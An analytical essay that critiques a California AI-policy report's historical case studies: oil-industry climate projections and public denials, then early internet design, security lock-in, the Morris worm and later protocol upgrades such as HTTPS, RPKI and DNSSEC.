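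Bommasani and colleagues quote Laurmann's warning that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt", but they leave out its date and the assumption behind it. On his concluding slide, Laurmann put the halt at about 2025, after 2.5°C of warming, assuming that carbon dioxide grew by 3% a year. He must have meant annual emissions, because a concentration growing at 3% a year would double in 23 years, and he didn't expect the doubling until 2038 at that rate.

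His dates also conflict. On another slide he expected 2.5°C of warming in 2038, with "major economic consequences" that would vary strongly by region. The minutes do not explain the 13-year gap. He called the error in climate modelling "very large" and noted that nobody had worked out the margin of error for the economic costs.

Emissions from fossil fuels have since grown at about half the rate Laurmann assumed. In 2025 the world was roughly 1.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and its economy was still growing. The missed date does not by itself refute his forecast, which assumed faster growth in emissions, but he had little basis for saying that 2.5°C of warming would end economic growth.

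He had better grounds for worrying about time, because new energy sources take decades to spread. He told the task force that there might be no leeway for delay. He also thought the immediate problem would ease considerably if fossil fuel use grew by no more than 2% a year, though he wanted someone to check this. The task force discussed studying how a new energy source could come into worldwide use. It also discussed API's comments on a Department of Energy paper, so the industry and the government were already corresponding about the subject.

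### What the public read in *Two Energy Futures*

Six months later API published *Two Energy Futures: A National Choice for the 80s*, a booklet arguing for more fossil fuel production. *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (Franta, 2021) compares the booklet with what API had heard in private. API told readers that some scientists expected carbon dioxide to raise temperatures worldwide, but assured them that others were "more sanguine". It named the astronomer Carl Sagan as one who saw a cooling effect working against the greenhouse effect.

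Sagan's article was less reassuring than API's account of it. He and two colleagues estimated that deforestation and the spread of deserts, which make the Earth's surface reflect more sunlight, had cooled the planet by about 1°C over thousands of years. By their estimate, another degree of cooling by 2100 would require people to turn nearly all the land into desert, salt flats or cleared ground, and would only partly offset the warming from fossil fuels. API cited a magazine's summary rather than the article itself, so carelessness might explain some of the error.

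The rest is harder to explain as carelessness. API quoted a claim from the World Coal Study, which fossil fuel companies had helped pay for, that current knowledge did not justify delaying the expansion of coal. API called this consistent with the 1979 World Climate Conference, but delegates there had said it was urgent to foresee and prevent harmful man-made changes in climate. API mentioned neither Laurmann's briefing nor the 1968 report. Franta, who discloses that he has worked as a consultant on climate lawsuits, calls the booklet disinformation. That word seems fair for the passage on Sagan, but he does not show that the booklet influenced any decision.

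### Exxon's projections

In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. He used a graph from a paper that the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell had published four months earlier. Exxon then began its own modelling, usually with academic co-authors. It used energy balance models, which track how much heat the Earth receives from the sun, how much it radiates to space, and how much the oceans absorb. This absorption delays warming at the surface.

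In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested every projection they could find in the company's records. They found 16, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections and copied the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues converted each graph or table into numbers and compared these with observed temperatures from the year of publication to 2019, or to the end of the projection if that came first.

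The first test compared projected and observed warming per decade. A good climate model can fail this test because of a wrong assumption about emissions, so a second test compared projected and observed warming for a given amount of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. For carbon dioxide alone, the forcing in watts per square metre is about 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the later one. Doubling the concentration therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. A projection passed either test if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero.

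Bommasani and colleagues write that Exxon's researchers modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". The range is the share of projections that passed the first test, not a measure of how close a typical forecast came. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Some graphs showed several projections for different levels of emissions, and if each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 passed, or 83%. On the second test, 75% passed, counted either way.

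A separate measure, the skill score, is closer to what most readers would call accuracy. It compares a forecast's errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than "no change" scores zero. Suppose a model predicts warming of 0.24°C a decade and the world warms by 0.18°C. The model's errors are about a third as large as those of the no-change forecast, so it scores about 67%. That was also the average for all 16 projections. Projections from Exxon's own models averaged 72% on the first test and 75% on the second.

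The two measures can give different results. A projection in a 1982 briefing, which Exxon marked as proprietary, had a skill score of 82% but narrowly failed the pass-or-fail test. Forecasts with wide margins of error also pass that test more easily. Only three of the 12 graphs and tables gave no margins, and they included both of the ones that failed. Black's 1977 projection greatly overestimated the warming and was less accurate than a forecast of no change.

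Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised plaintiffs in climate cases, but they used a method that other researchers had already applied to 18 academic and government projections. Those projections had an average skill score of 69% and predicted 0.19°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.20°C for the projections in Exxon's records. Exxon therefore knew about as much as outside scientists did, and there is little sign that it knew more. Exxon's highest-scoring projection, at 99%, came from a 1985 chapter by Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery, which the US Department of Energy published.

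### When Exxon's public line diverged

Bommasani and colleagues date the companies' modelling to between the 1960s and the 1980s and describe the public denials as if they came from the same years. This is right for API in 1980, but most of the contradictions that Supran and colleagues document for Exxon came later. In a 1988 memo, an Exxon public affairs manager proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation".

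The company's scientists had given margins of error of about 21%, against 16% for independent researchers, and neither range included zero warming. Raymond could have defended a claim that the rate of warming was uncertain, but in 2000 he wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had concluded that the evidence pointed to a human influence.

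Exxon's scientists had also predicted when human-caused warming could be distinguished from natural variation. Estimates in ten internal reports and one published paper centred on 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced that finding in 1995. In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 ppm of carbon dioxide. The 1982 projection put the difference at 1.3°C. The oil companies manufactured doubt much as the tobacco companies had, although no court has yet examined the oil industry's conduct as thoroughly as Judge Kessler examined the tobacco industry's.

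### Whether the evidence was speculative or conclusive

Bommasani and colleagues write that the industry's internal documents recorded "speculative yet potentially irreversible consequences". A few pages later they call the companies' internal evidence "conclusive". Both could be true if "conclusive" applied to the warming and "speculative" to the damage it would do, but Bommasani and colleagues do not draw that distinction. How conclusive the evidence was also depends on the date of the document.

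| Date | What the evidence supported | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | Carbon dioxide was rising, mostly because of fossil fuels | How much warming would follow, and what damage it would do |
| 1980 | Large warming was likely if emissions kept growing | The timing, the regional effects and the economic cost |
| 1982–85 | Several independent models agreed on a rough rate of warming | Nobody could yet detect the human contribution in temperature records |
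| 1995–2001 | Scientists had detected a human influence, with growing confidence | The size of future warming and damage |

"Conclusive" is therefore too strong a word for the evidence in the years Bommasani and colleagues describe, and it weakens their argument. They want to use the energy case to show that governments can reasonably act on a forecast before the harm appears. If the evidence had been conclusive, governments would have faced no evidence dilemma.

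Supran and colleagues needed temperatures up to 2019 to calculate the high scores, so the scores do not make the modelling conclusive either. A minister in 1985 had to judge the models on other grounds, and there were good ones. Physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, the Mauna Loa record showed the gas accumulating, and separate groups of modellers were getting similar answers. Grounds like these justify using simulations as evidence, but they depend on a tested theory behind the model, which AI developers' safety tests still lack.

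Other forecasts from the same files turned out to be wrong. Laurmann expected growth to stop in 2025. The World Coal Study assumed that oil would soon run short and that only synthetic fuel made from coal could replace it. Judging forecasting by the temperature projections alone would overstate its accuracy.

### Whether independent assessment would have changed policy

Bommasani and colleagues argue that third-party assessment could have given governments the evidence for a more effective response, but governments already had a great deal of that evidence. It included the 1965 presidential report and *Workshop on the Global Effects of Carbon Dioxide from Fossil Fuels* (Elliott and Machta, 1979), which collected the proceedings of a March 1977 meeting for the Department of Energy's own research programme.

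In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney and independent of fossil fuel companies, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In the report's foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Exxon's files would have confirmed the report but added little to it.

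The following year the leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, agreed to promote a doubling of coal production. According to Franta, Carroll Wilson, who directed the World Coal Study, had lobbied President Carter for a tripling. Carter's government had the Charney report, but it also faced an oil crisis, and coal offered a way to depend less on imported oil.

Cost was itself a serious obstacle. The National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, part of the 1977 study *Energy and Climate*, noted that no alternative to fossil fuels was yet satisfactory for universal use and that conversion would take many decades. Governments also had a reason to wait for one another, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries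 from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The senators' objections were to the terms, so a better forecast would not have answered them.

In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole over Antarctica. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were expected. By comparison, the physics of climate change was better understood in some respects, but the remedy was far more expensive.

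The companies are still open to blame, because lobbying and doubt could make politicians feel free to postpone a hard decision. This was especially true in the United States, where an industry group called the Global Climate Coalition campaigned against binding limits on emissions throughout the 1990s. It is hard to estimate how much delay the campaign caused, but it is more likely to have weakened American policy than to account for the growth of emissions worldwide.

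Independent assessment might have helped most by checking what companies said in public. A reviewer with access to the task force's minutes could have asked why *Two Energy Futures* omitted Laurmann's warning, and could have called Sagan to find out what he thought. An admission by Exxon might also have persuaded people who distrusted environmentalists and government scientists. These benefits are more modest than those Bommasani and colleagues suggest, but they do not depend on companies having bad motives, and the California report does not attribute such motives to AI developers.

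### The Stern Review and the price of waiting

Bommasani and colleagues use the 2006 Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, to show that acting on forecasts can save money. They cite its estimate that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world GDP a year, while inaction would cost 5% and perhaps as much as 20%.

Stern's team calculated the larger figures by modelling many possible futures over two centuries and beyond, then converting the damage into an equivalent permanent loss. A 5% loss means that climate change would be as bad as losing 5% of consumption every year, starting now and continuing forever. It is not a forecast of GDP in any particular year. The 20% figure adds harm to health and the environment, a stronger response of the climate to greenhouse gases, and extra weight for losses in poor countries. Spending the 1% would avoid only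 part of the loss, because some warming would happen anyway. Stern raised the 1% estimate to about 2% in 2008.

Most of the damage lies far in the future, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. Economists commonly write it as r = δ + ηg, where δ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, the discount rate was 1.4%.

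William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected that people demand much higher returns when they invest their own money. With δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 5.5%. Preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate, but only 47 cents at 5.5%.

Stern's defenders reply that market returns show how people treat their own future but cannot settle what they owe to people not yet born. Partha Dasgupta, another economist, accepted a low δ but thought an η of 1 gave too little weight to the likelihood that later generations would be richer. Martin Weitzman of Harvard thought Stern might be right for a different reason, because a small chance of catastrophe could justify strong action even at a higher discount rate. Laurmann had already told the task force in 1980 that the present importance of future damage depended strongly on the choice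 of discount rate. Bommasani and colleagues give Stern's percentages without mentioning the dispute, so readers may mistake a contested ethical judgement for a finding of climate science.

### The climate deception lawsuits

Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies, alleging that they misled the public about climate change. Bommasani and colleagues write that the companies faced lawsuits "over their deceit", though most of these cases have been delayed for years by disputes over which courts and which law should govern them. Exxon won the best-known trial so far in 2019, when a New York judge found that the state had not proved that the company misled investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation. He did not have to decide whether Exxon had misled the public about the science.

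In 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to move several of the cases from state to federal courts, where the companies expected to do better. Since then, the supreme courts of Hawaii and Colorado have allowed suits by Honolulu and Boulder to go ahead, while trial judges in Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania have dismissed similar ones. In 2025 the companies asked the Supreme Court to review the Boulder decision, with support from the Trump administration. At the end of that year the request was still pending, and no American jury had decided whether an oil company deceived the public about climate science.

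The companies' main defence is that emissions cross borders, so federal law preempts state damages for their effects. The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over deceptive marketing, which states have always policed. The companies also claim a constitutional right to take part in public policy debates, and Exxon accuses its critics of quoting its documents selectively.

They also argue that the danger was public knowledge. They can cite the 1965 and 1979 reports, which also make it doubtful that more disclosure would have changed policy. The argument is weaker against a charge of deception. Judge Kessler found that tobacco companies had committed fraud even though they, too, said that everyone knew the risks of smoking.

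## How early internet design made security hard to add later

The US government paid for the internet's design, engineers described many of its flaws in print, and no company hid its early weaknesses from the public. Bommasani and colleagues use the case to illustrate lock-in, a strong form of path dependence in which a known flaw persists because replacing the design is too expensive or needs too many parties to agree. They argue that policymakers missed a chance to secure the network while it was small. This argument fits internet routing fairly well, but it fits their main example, the Morris worm of 1988, rather badly.

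### Packets, trusted hosts and the edges of the network

In 1969 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began connecting research computers through the ARPANET. A few years later it wanted to link this network to others, including one that carried data by radio. Its engineers wrote two sets of rules, or protocols, to do this, the Internet Protocol (IP) and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP).

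The sending computer splits a message into packets and labels each one with two addresses, its own and the destination's. Routers, originally called gateways, read the destination address and pass the packet along. Some packets get lost or arrive out of order, so TCP, which runs on the computers at each end, called hosts, sorts them and has missing ones sent again. The sending host fills in its own return address, as a letter writer does on an envelope, and a router can deliver the packet without checking that address.

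The best account of the designers' priorities is *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988), written by an MIT engineer who was the internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s. The main goal was to connect existing networks. Clark listed seven further goals in order of importance: keeping communication going when networks or gateways failed, supporting different kinds of service, accommodating different kinds of network, allowing many organisations to manage the network, keeping costs low, making new hosts easy to attach, and accounting for the resources people used. He wrote that a different order would have produced an entirely different network.

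Security is not on the list. In a 2013 commentary, Clark found the omission odd and could no longer reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. His original text did not hint that somebody might cause a failure on purpose, although the first goal might look like a security goal because the network was meant for military use. When he listed goals for a possible new internet around 2008, he put security first.

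The top goal also led the designers to rely on the hosts. A conversation would end if a gateway holding its record failed, so they kept the record on the two hosts instead. Clark calls this approach fate-sharing, because the record is lost only if a host is. It made the network robust and the gateways simple, but it left the gateways with little means of restraining a host that broke the rules. The designers accepted the risk because early experiments involved only a few versions of the host software, which they could control. In 2013 Clark wrote that they had anticipated the problem of misbehaving hosts but "clearly had no view as to how to think about it".

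A more general principle supported the same conclusion. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered how to copy a file safely between two computers. The network might damage the data, but so might either disk, either computer's memory or a bug in the copying program. The program therefore has to check the finished copy against the original even if the network is perfectly reliable, and once it does, that reliability adds little except speed.

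Programmers using an MIT network overlooked that it checked each packet as it travelled between gateways but not while it sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and gradually corrupted an operating system's source code. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printed listings.

Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypted messages, users would have to trust it with the keys, the data would be readable again when it reached the host, and the application would still have to check that the message was genuine. An application that did its own encryption avoided these problems. They saw a use for encryption inside the network, as a safeguard against users who sent out information they should have kept secret. They had a good argument for leaving security to the applications,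 but most early applications did without it. Telnet, the standard program for logging in to a distant computer, sent passwords across the network as readable text.

### How lock-in forms

On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET's managers switched off its old protocol and required every host to use TCP/IP. They could do this because the network had only a few hundred hosts and one main funder. The internet had about 56,000 hosts by October 1988 and more than a million by the end of 1992. Nobody could order that many owners to change their software on the same day, so a new protocol had to work alongside the old one. Owners had less reason to switch while the old protocol still worked.

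Internet addresses show how an early design choice can become hard to change, even when security is not the issue. In the mid-1970s, according to Clark, somebody proposed variable-length addresses, but routers of the time would have struggled to read them at 1.5 megabits a second. The designers chose a fixed length of 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. The choice was sensible, but it became a serious constraint. Engineers agreed on IPv6, a replacement with longer addresses, in the 1990s, but in 2025 it still carried slightly less than half of the traffic between Google and its users.

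Routing has a similar history, with worse consequences for security. Since 1989, the networks that make up the internet have used the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. Each network passes these announcements to its neighbours. BGP has no built-in way to check that a network has the right to the addresses it announces.

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did this by announcing a false route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. It meant the route only for use within Pakistan, but a provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. YouTube had announced the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024, and routers prefer the more specific of two routes, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan. The site was unreachable for most people for about two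 hours.

The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record. RPKI can protect a block of addresses only if its holder has published a record and other networks check announcements against it.

Suppose a share *s* of address holders sign records and a share *v* of networks check them. If signing and checking are independent, and every network matters equally, the system protects a share *s* × *v* of the possible connections. It protects 1% of them when a tenth of each group takes part, and 25% when half of each does. The first adopters therefore do all the work of adopting the system and get almost no protection from it. Real networks differ greatly in size, and this helps because one large provider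 that rejects false routes also protects many of its customers.

RPKI confirms only where a route starts. A stronger system, BGPsec, verifies every network along the way, but it gives full protection only if all of them take part. If a random half of all networks took part, the chance that a path of four networks would be fully protected is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Engineers published the BGPsec standard in 2017, and hardly any networks use it.

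Slow adoption does not by itself prove lock-in. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that people often keep an inferior design because switching would cost more than it was worth. Clark noted in 2013 that operators still set many routes by hand, as they had in 1988, and said it was unclear whether the cause was poor architecture or the difficulty of the task. The case for lock-in is stronger for route authentication, because engineers have had workable designs since about 2000 and the main obstacle has been getting other networks to take part.

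### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he wrote the self-copying program that bears his name. On 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at MIT, to disguise the fact that it came from Cornell. The fullest legal account is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the decision on his appeal, which describes four ways the worm got into other machines:

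- It used a bug in Sendmail, a program for handling email, which allowed a distant computer to send commands in place of a message.
- It sent the "finger" program, which gave out information about users, more text than the program had room for. The excess overwrote part of the computer's memory and made it run the worm's instructions.
- It took advantage of "trusted hosts", a feature that let a user of one computer log in to another without a password.
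- It guessed passwords, trying likely words in quick succession.

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. A programmer could have defeated this check by making a clean computer report that it was infected. To get around that, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported an infection. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check the same computer. A computer that received 70 checks would gain about ten extra copies, each of which looked for more computers. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, but people did that only every week or two, and by then the computer had usually stopped working.

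Within an hour many sites had reported the worm. According to *Tour of the Worm*, at 11.28 that night Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center posted a warning that the worm had already hit Berkeley, San Diego, Stanford and two government laboratories. About an hour later Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris at Harvard, anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but the message got stuck at a relay computer and arrived too late to help.

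GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found that university experts had removed the worm from most sites within two days. The worm had taken up staff and computing time but done no permanent damage. The auditors said a few changes could have made it far more destructive. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, however, described disruption lasting many days.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. GAO said up to 6,000, and Spafford said only that there were thousands. *Plan Sought to Keep ‘Viruses’ From a Computer Network*, a 1989 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, put the size of the network at more than 60,000 computers, so 6,000 infections would be about 10%. Bommasani and colleagues give 5–10%. But the figure of 6,000 apparently began at MIT as a guess that a tenth of roughly 60,000 machines had caught the worm. If so, the count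 was calculated from the 10% estimate and can't be used to confirm it.

The worm's cost is just as uncertain. The Second Circuit recorded estimates from $200 to a little over $53,000 per installation. Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, put the total at $96 million for 6,200 computers, or about $15,500 per machine. That looks much too high beside the court's figures for whole sites, and the article also misdates the worm.

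A federal jury convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, which Spafford (1994) notes was outside the federal guidelines. On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit held that they only had to prove he meant to access the computers without permission. Morris also argued that he was an authorised user of the internet who had only exceeded his authorisation. The judges answered that he had used the mail and finger programs for a purpose quite unlike their intended one, and had entered computers where he had no account.

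Bommasani and colleagues conclude that courts fill the gap when legislators have written no specific rules. This is partly right. GAO warned in 1989 that no federal statute specifically made such conduct a crime, and judges had to work out what Congress meant by "intentionally" in the 1986 law. But Congress had passed that law to deal with people who broke into computers, and it was enough to convict one of them.

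Within weeks of the worm, DARPA also set up a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University to help sites deal with attacks. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) listed the lack of a central point for security among the weaknesses that helped the worm spread. In July 1989, a GAO official said security had improved since the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. Bommasani and colleagues are right that officials concentrated on handling incidents and did not change the network's structure.

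### Flaws in hosts and flaws in the network

A different network structure would not have stopped the worm. The Sendmail and finger bugs were programming mistakes in Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, and weak passwords were the fault of users and administrators. Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere wrote fixes within a day or so. The bugs were not locked in, because an administrator who installed the fixes protected that computer at once, whatever anyone else did.

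Trusted hosts are a harder case. The feature relied on the network to identify the calling computer correctly, and IP had no way to prove that identity. But Morris's worm did not need to fake its address, because it was calling from computers that really were on the trusted list. Encryption would not have helped either, because the worm would still have reached its next target over the encrypted connection.

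Morris had already given much better evidence of a flaw in the network itself. In 1985, while working at Bell Laboratories, he described how an attacker could impersonate a trusted host by sending packets that carried its address. The target's replies would go to the real host, so the attacker would have to guess a number they contained, and Berkeley's software made that number easy to predict. Steven Bellovin, also of Bell Laboratories, published a longer survey of such weaknesses in 1989. At Christmas 1994 somebody used Morris's technique to break into the computers of a security researcher in San Diego.

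Software writers made the numbers harder to guess, but they could not make IP verify who had sent a packet. Attackers still forge addresses when they flood a website with traffic. Since 1998 engineers have urged each network to block outgoing packets with false return addresses. The burden falls on the network that does the blocking, while the benefit goes mainly to other networks, and many networks still have not done it. Bommasani and colleagues need an example like this for their claim about architecture, and the Morris worm does not provide one.

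### Errors in the California report's account

Computer worms existed before the Morris worm, which Bommasani and colleagues call "the world's first computer worm". A program called Creeper moved between ARPANET computers in 1971, and Xerox researchers published results in 1982 from their experiments with programs they named worms. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* more carefully calls Morris's program the first major attack across a whole network.

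The California report also says that Morris wanted to count the computers on the internet and did not intend the worm to replicate. According to the Second Circuit, his goal was to demonstrate the weakness of network security. Counting may have been part of his purpose, but he certainly meant the worm to copy itself, and he misjudged how fast it would replicate. The report's reference list attributes the 1991 decision to a federal trial court in the Southern District of New York, but the Second Circuit issued it, and Morris was tried in the Northern District. Morris was probably not the first person convicted under the 1986 Act, either, since a Chicago court had found a teenager, Herbert Zinn, guilty in 1989.

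The evidence of early warnings is weaker than it looks. Theodore Linden's 1976 article is about the structure of operating systems. The 339 computer crimes it cites date from 1974, before the internet existed, when much computer crime consisted of employees defrauding their employers. The Internet Governance Project raised this objection to the draft, but the final version still cites the article as evidence of a need for "internet security protocols".

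The California report could have cited two earlier warnings that are more relevant than Linden's article. In 1972 a report for the US Air Force by James Anderson described the type of error that Morris later exploited in the finger program. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, an ARPANET engineer, warned his colleagues that many users had passwords that were easy to guess and that outsiders were getting into the network. Both warnings came about 15 years before the worm, so the California report's "decades earlier" is an exaggeration. Like Linden's article, they were mostly about hosts.

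Bommasani and colleagues give two figures for today's losses that do not agree. They say that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence put the losses "to consumers" at 0.9–4.1% of GDP. The second figure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which estimated losses of between about $168 billion and $770 billion for 2016, many thousands of times larger than "millions". That estimate covers the whole economy and is based on surveys of businesses, so consumers bear the losses only to the extent that companies pass them on.

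Neither figure measures what the early design has cost. Cybercrime includes email fraud, theft by employees and attacks on badly maintained software, which would exist even with perfect protocols. The report's last example, the theft of records on 22.1 million people from the federal personnel office, also does not isolate the effect of the early design, because the intruders used a contractor's stolen login details and the office had not required a second proof of identity.

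### Whether there was an opportunity to miss

The Internet Governance Project's reviewer objects more broadly that there was never an opportunity to miss around 1975, when the Bell telephone monopoly was intact and personal computers hardly existed. He thinks people can anticipate a new technology's effects for three or four years at most. In his view, an open design and free competition produced rapid growth, and engineers then dealt with security problems as they appeared.

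He was reading the March draft. The final report keeps the phrase "missed opportunity" but does not date the opportunity, and it discusses a 2002 study before saying that the opportunity had passed. His argument about 1975 therefore does not rule out an opportunity in the 1980s or 1990s. He also says that the Internet Protocol was not defined until six years after 1975. That is true of the final standard, but Clark dates the first proposal to about 1973, so the designers were already making choices by 1975.

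Some of the internet's early design choices concerned encryption. By 1975 the ARPANET's main contractor had built a device that encrypted packets for military users. Between 1975 and 1980 DARPA paid for a more ambitious system that encrypted TCP/IP traffic between hosts and distributed the keys automatically, and the prototype worked. Vint Cerf, who designed TCP with Bob Kahn, has said that he also worked on a secure version of the internet with the National Security Agency. The technology was classified, so he could not share it with the colleagues building the public version.

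The government also restricted civilian research. In 1977 an employee of the agency warned a professional society that publishing papers on cryptography might break the rules on exporting weapons. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on a university researcher's patent application for an encryption device, though they withdrew the order within months. The reviewer is right that knowledge of encryption was still spreading in 1975, but the government was one reason it spread slowly.

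The science was also very young. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, in November 1976. *Secure Communication Using Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell, February 1984) still presented the feasibility of secure protocols between end users as a recent research result. It described one for programs that run procedures on other computers, but a working laboratory design was still some way from software that every manufacturer could install.

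The reviewer is probably right about 1975. A better date for the opportunity would be between about 1983, when DARPA could still make every host change its software, and the early 1990s, when commercial networks joined in large numbers. BGP was new in 1989, and engineers could have required signed routes while only hundreds of networks used it. The signatures would have strained the routers of the time, but a few hundred operators, many dependent on government money, would have been much easier to persuade than today's tens of thousands.

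The Internet Governance Project's second argument is about power. Governments and telephone companies backed a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection, which lost to the internet after years of committee work. The reviewer argues that if officials had controlled the internet's development, telephone companies would have protected their revenue, authoritarian governments would have kept out unwelcome information, and copyright owners would have restricted the copying of files.

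This is a good argument against giving one authority control over the whole technology, but it has less force against a customer setting conditions on what it pays for. DARPA funded the protocols and had already imposed TCP/IP on the ARPANET. It could have asked for signed routes or encrypted logins in the same way, without any power over what people used the network for.

Security might still have made the internet less open. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor who was a senior adviser on the California report, argued in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008) that much of the internet's value came from its "generativity", the capacity of a system to produce unexpected changes through contributions from anyone. Tim Berners-Lee, for example, could introduce the World Wide Web without asking any network operator for permission. Zittrain feared that worms and viruses would drive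 people towards locked devices that run only the programs their manufacturer allows.

Bommasani and colleagues take much of their account of the Morris worm from this book. They acknowledge that the early design brought "transformative benefits", but they do not ask how much of the benefit an early security rule would have prevented. The answer depends on the rule, since a central authority that approved every new program might well have stopped Berners-Lee from creating the web, while signed routes would have made no difference to him.

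### How permanent the flaws were

Bommasani and colleagues write that the security flaws in the internet's early design "had effectively become locked in". Engineers have since fixed some of them almost completely but others hardly at all.

| Upgrade | What it protects | Who has to act | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS (1995) | Data passing between a browser and a website | The website and the browser maker | 95–99% of pages that Chrome users open |
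| RPKI (2012) | The origin of a route | Address holders and other networks | Signed records for over half of IPv4 routes since May 2024 |
| DNSSEC (1997, revised 2005) | The answer when a computer looks up a website's address | Domain owners and the operators of lookup services | About one in twenty .com names, with around a third of users on services that check |

HTTPS encrypts web traffic and helps a browser confirm that it has reached the right site. For its first twenty years, websites used it mainly for payments and passwords. The delay in wider use harmed users. In 2010, a free program called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over the Facebook accounts of others on the same wireless network. According to Google, Chrome users loaded only 30–45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015. Then the non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that websites need, and browser makers started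 to label unencrypted sites as insecure. By about 2020, the share had passed 95%.

This happened quickly because a website and a browser can protect their own connection without waiting for the rest of the internet. Saltzer and colleagues had recommended putting encryption at these endpoints. The early designers' decision to leave security to the edges of the network therefore delayed encryption, but also allowed it to be added later without rebuilding the network.

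Government policy left a longer-lasting flaw in the same system. Until the late 1990s, the United States generally allowed companies to export only weak encryption, so they built a weak option into their products. In 2015, about fifteen years after the rule had lost its purpose, researchers showed that an attacker could force many browsers and websites to use that option. This is better evidence than the worm for the report's claim that early policy choices persist. Software makers removed the weak option within weeks of the discovery.

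Route security has improved more slowly, as expected when the benefit depends on many networks adopting it. Most of the largest providers now reject routes that conflict with a signed record, so a mistake like Pakistan Telecom's would spread much less far today. An attacker can still forge the path a route appears to have taken, which only BGPsec would prevent.

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system, has done worst. The domain name system turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. Without signatures, a computer accepts a reply if it carries the right identifying number, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way for an attacker to make enough guesses to succeed within minutes. Software makers then had computers vary a second number too, which raised the possible combinations to as many as four billion.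 They could do this without anyone else's cooperation, and it made DNSSEC seem less urgent. HTTPS reduced the need further, since a fake website usually cannot produce a valid certificate.

Attackers can still do harm by combining the remaining gaps. In April 2018, thieves announced false routes to Amazon's domain name servers and sent visitors to a copy of the cryptocurrency site MyEtherWallet. They took about $150,000, although the victims had to click past a browser warning first.

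Price also explains much of the low adoption of DNSSEC. In the Netherlands and Sweden, the organisations that run the national domains offered discounts for signed names, and about half or more of all names there are now signed, although both countries use the same old protocol as everyone else and had to overcome the same installed base.

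## Whether frontier AI developers withhold evidence of risk

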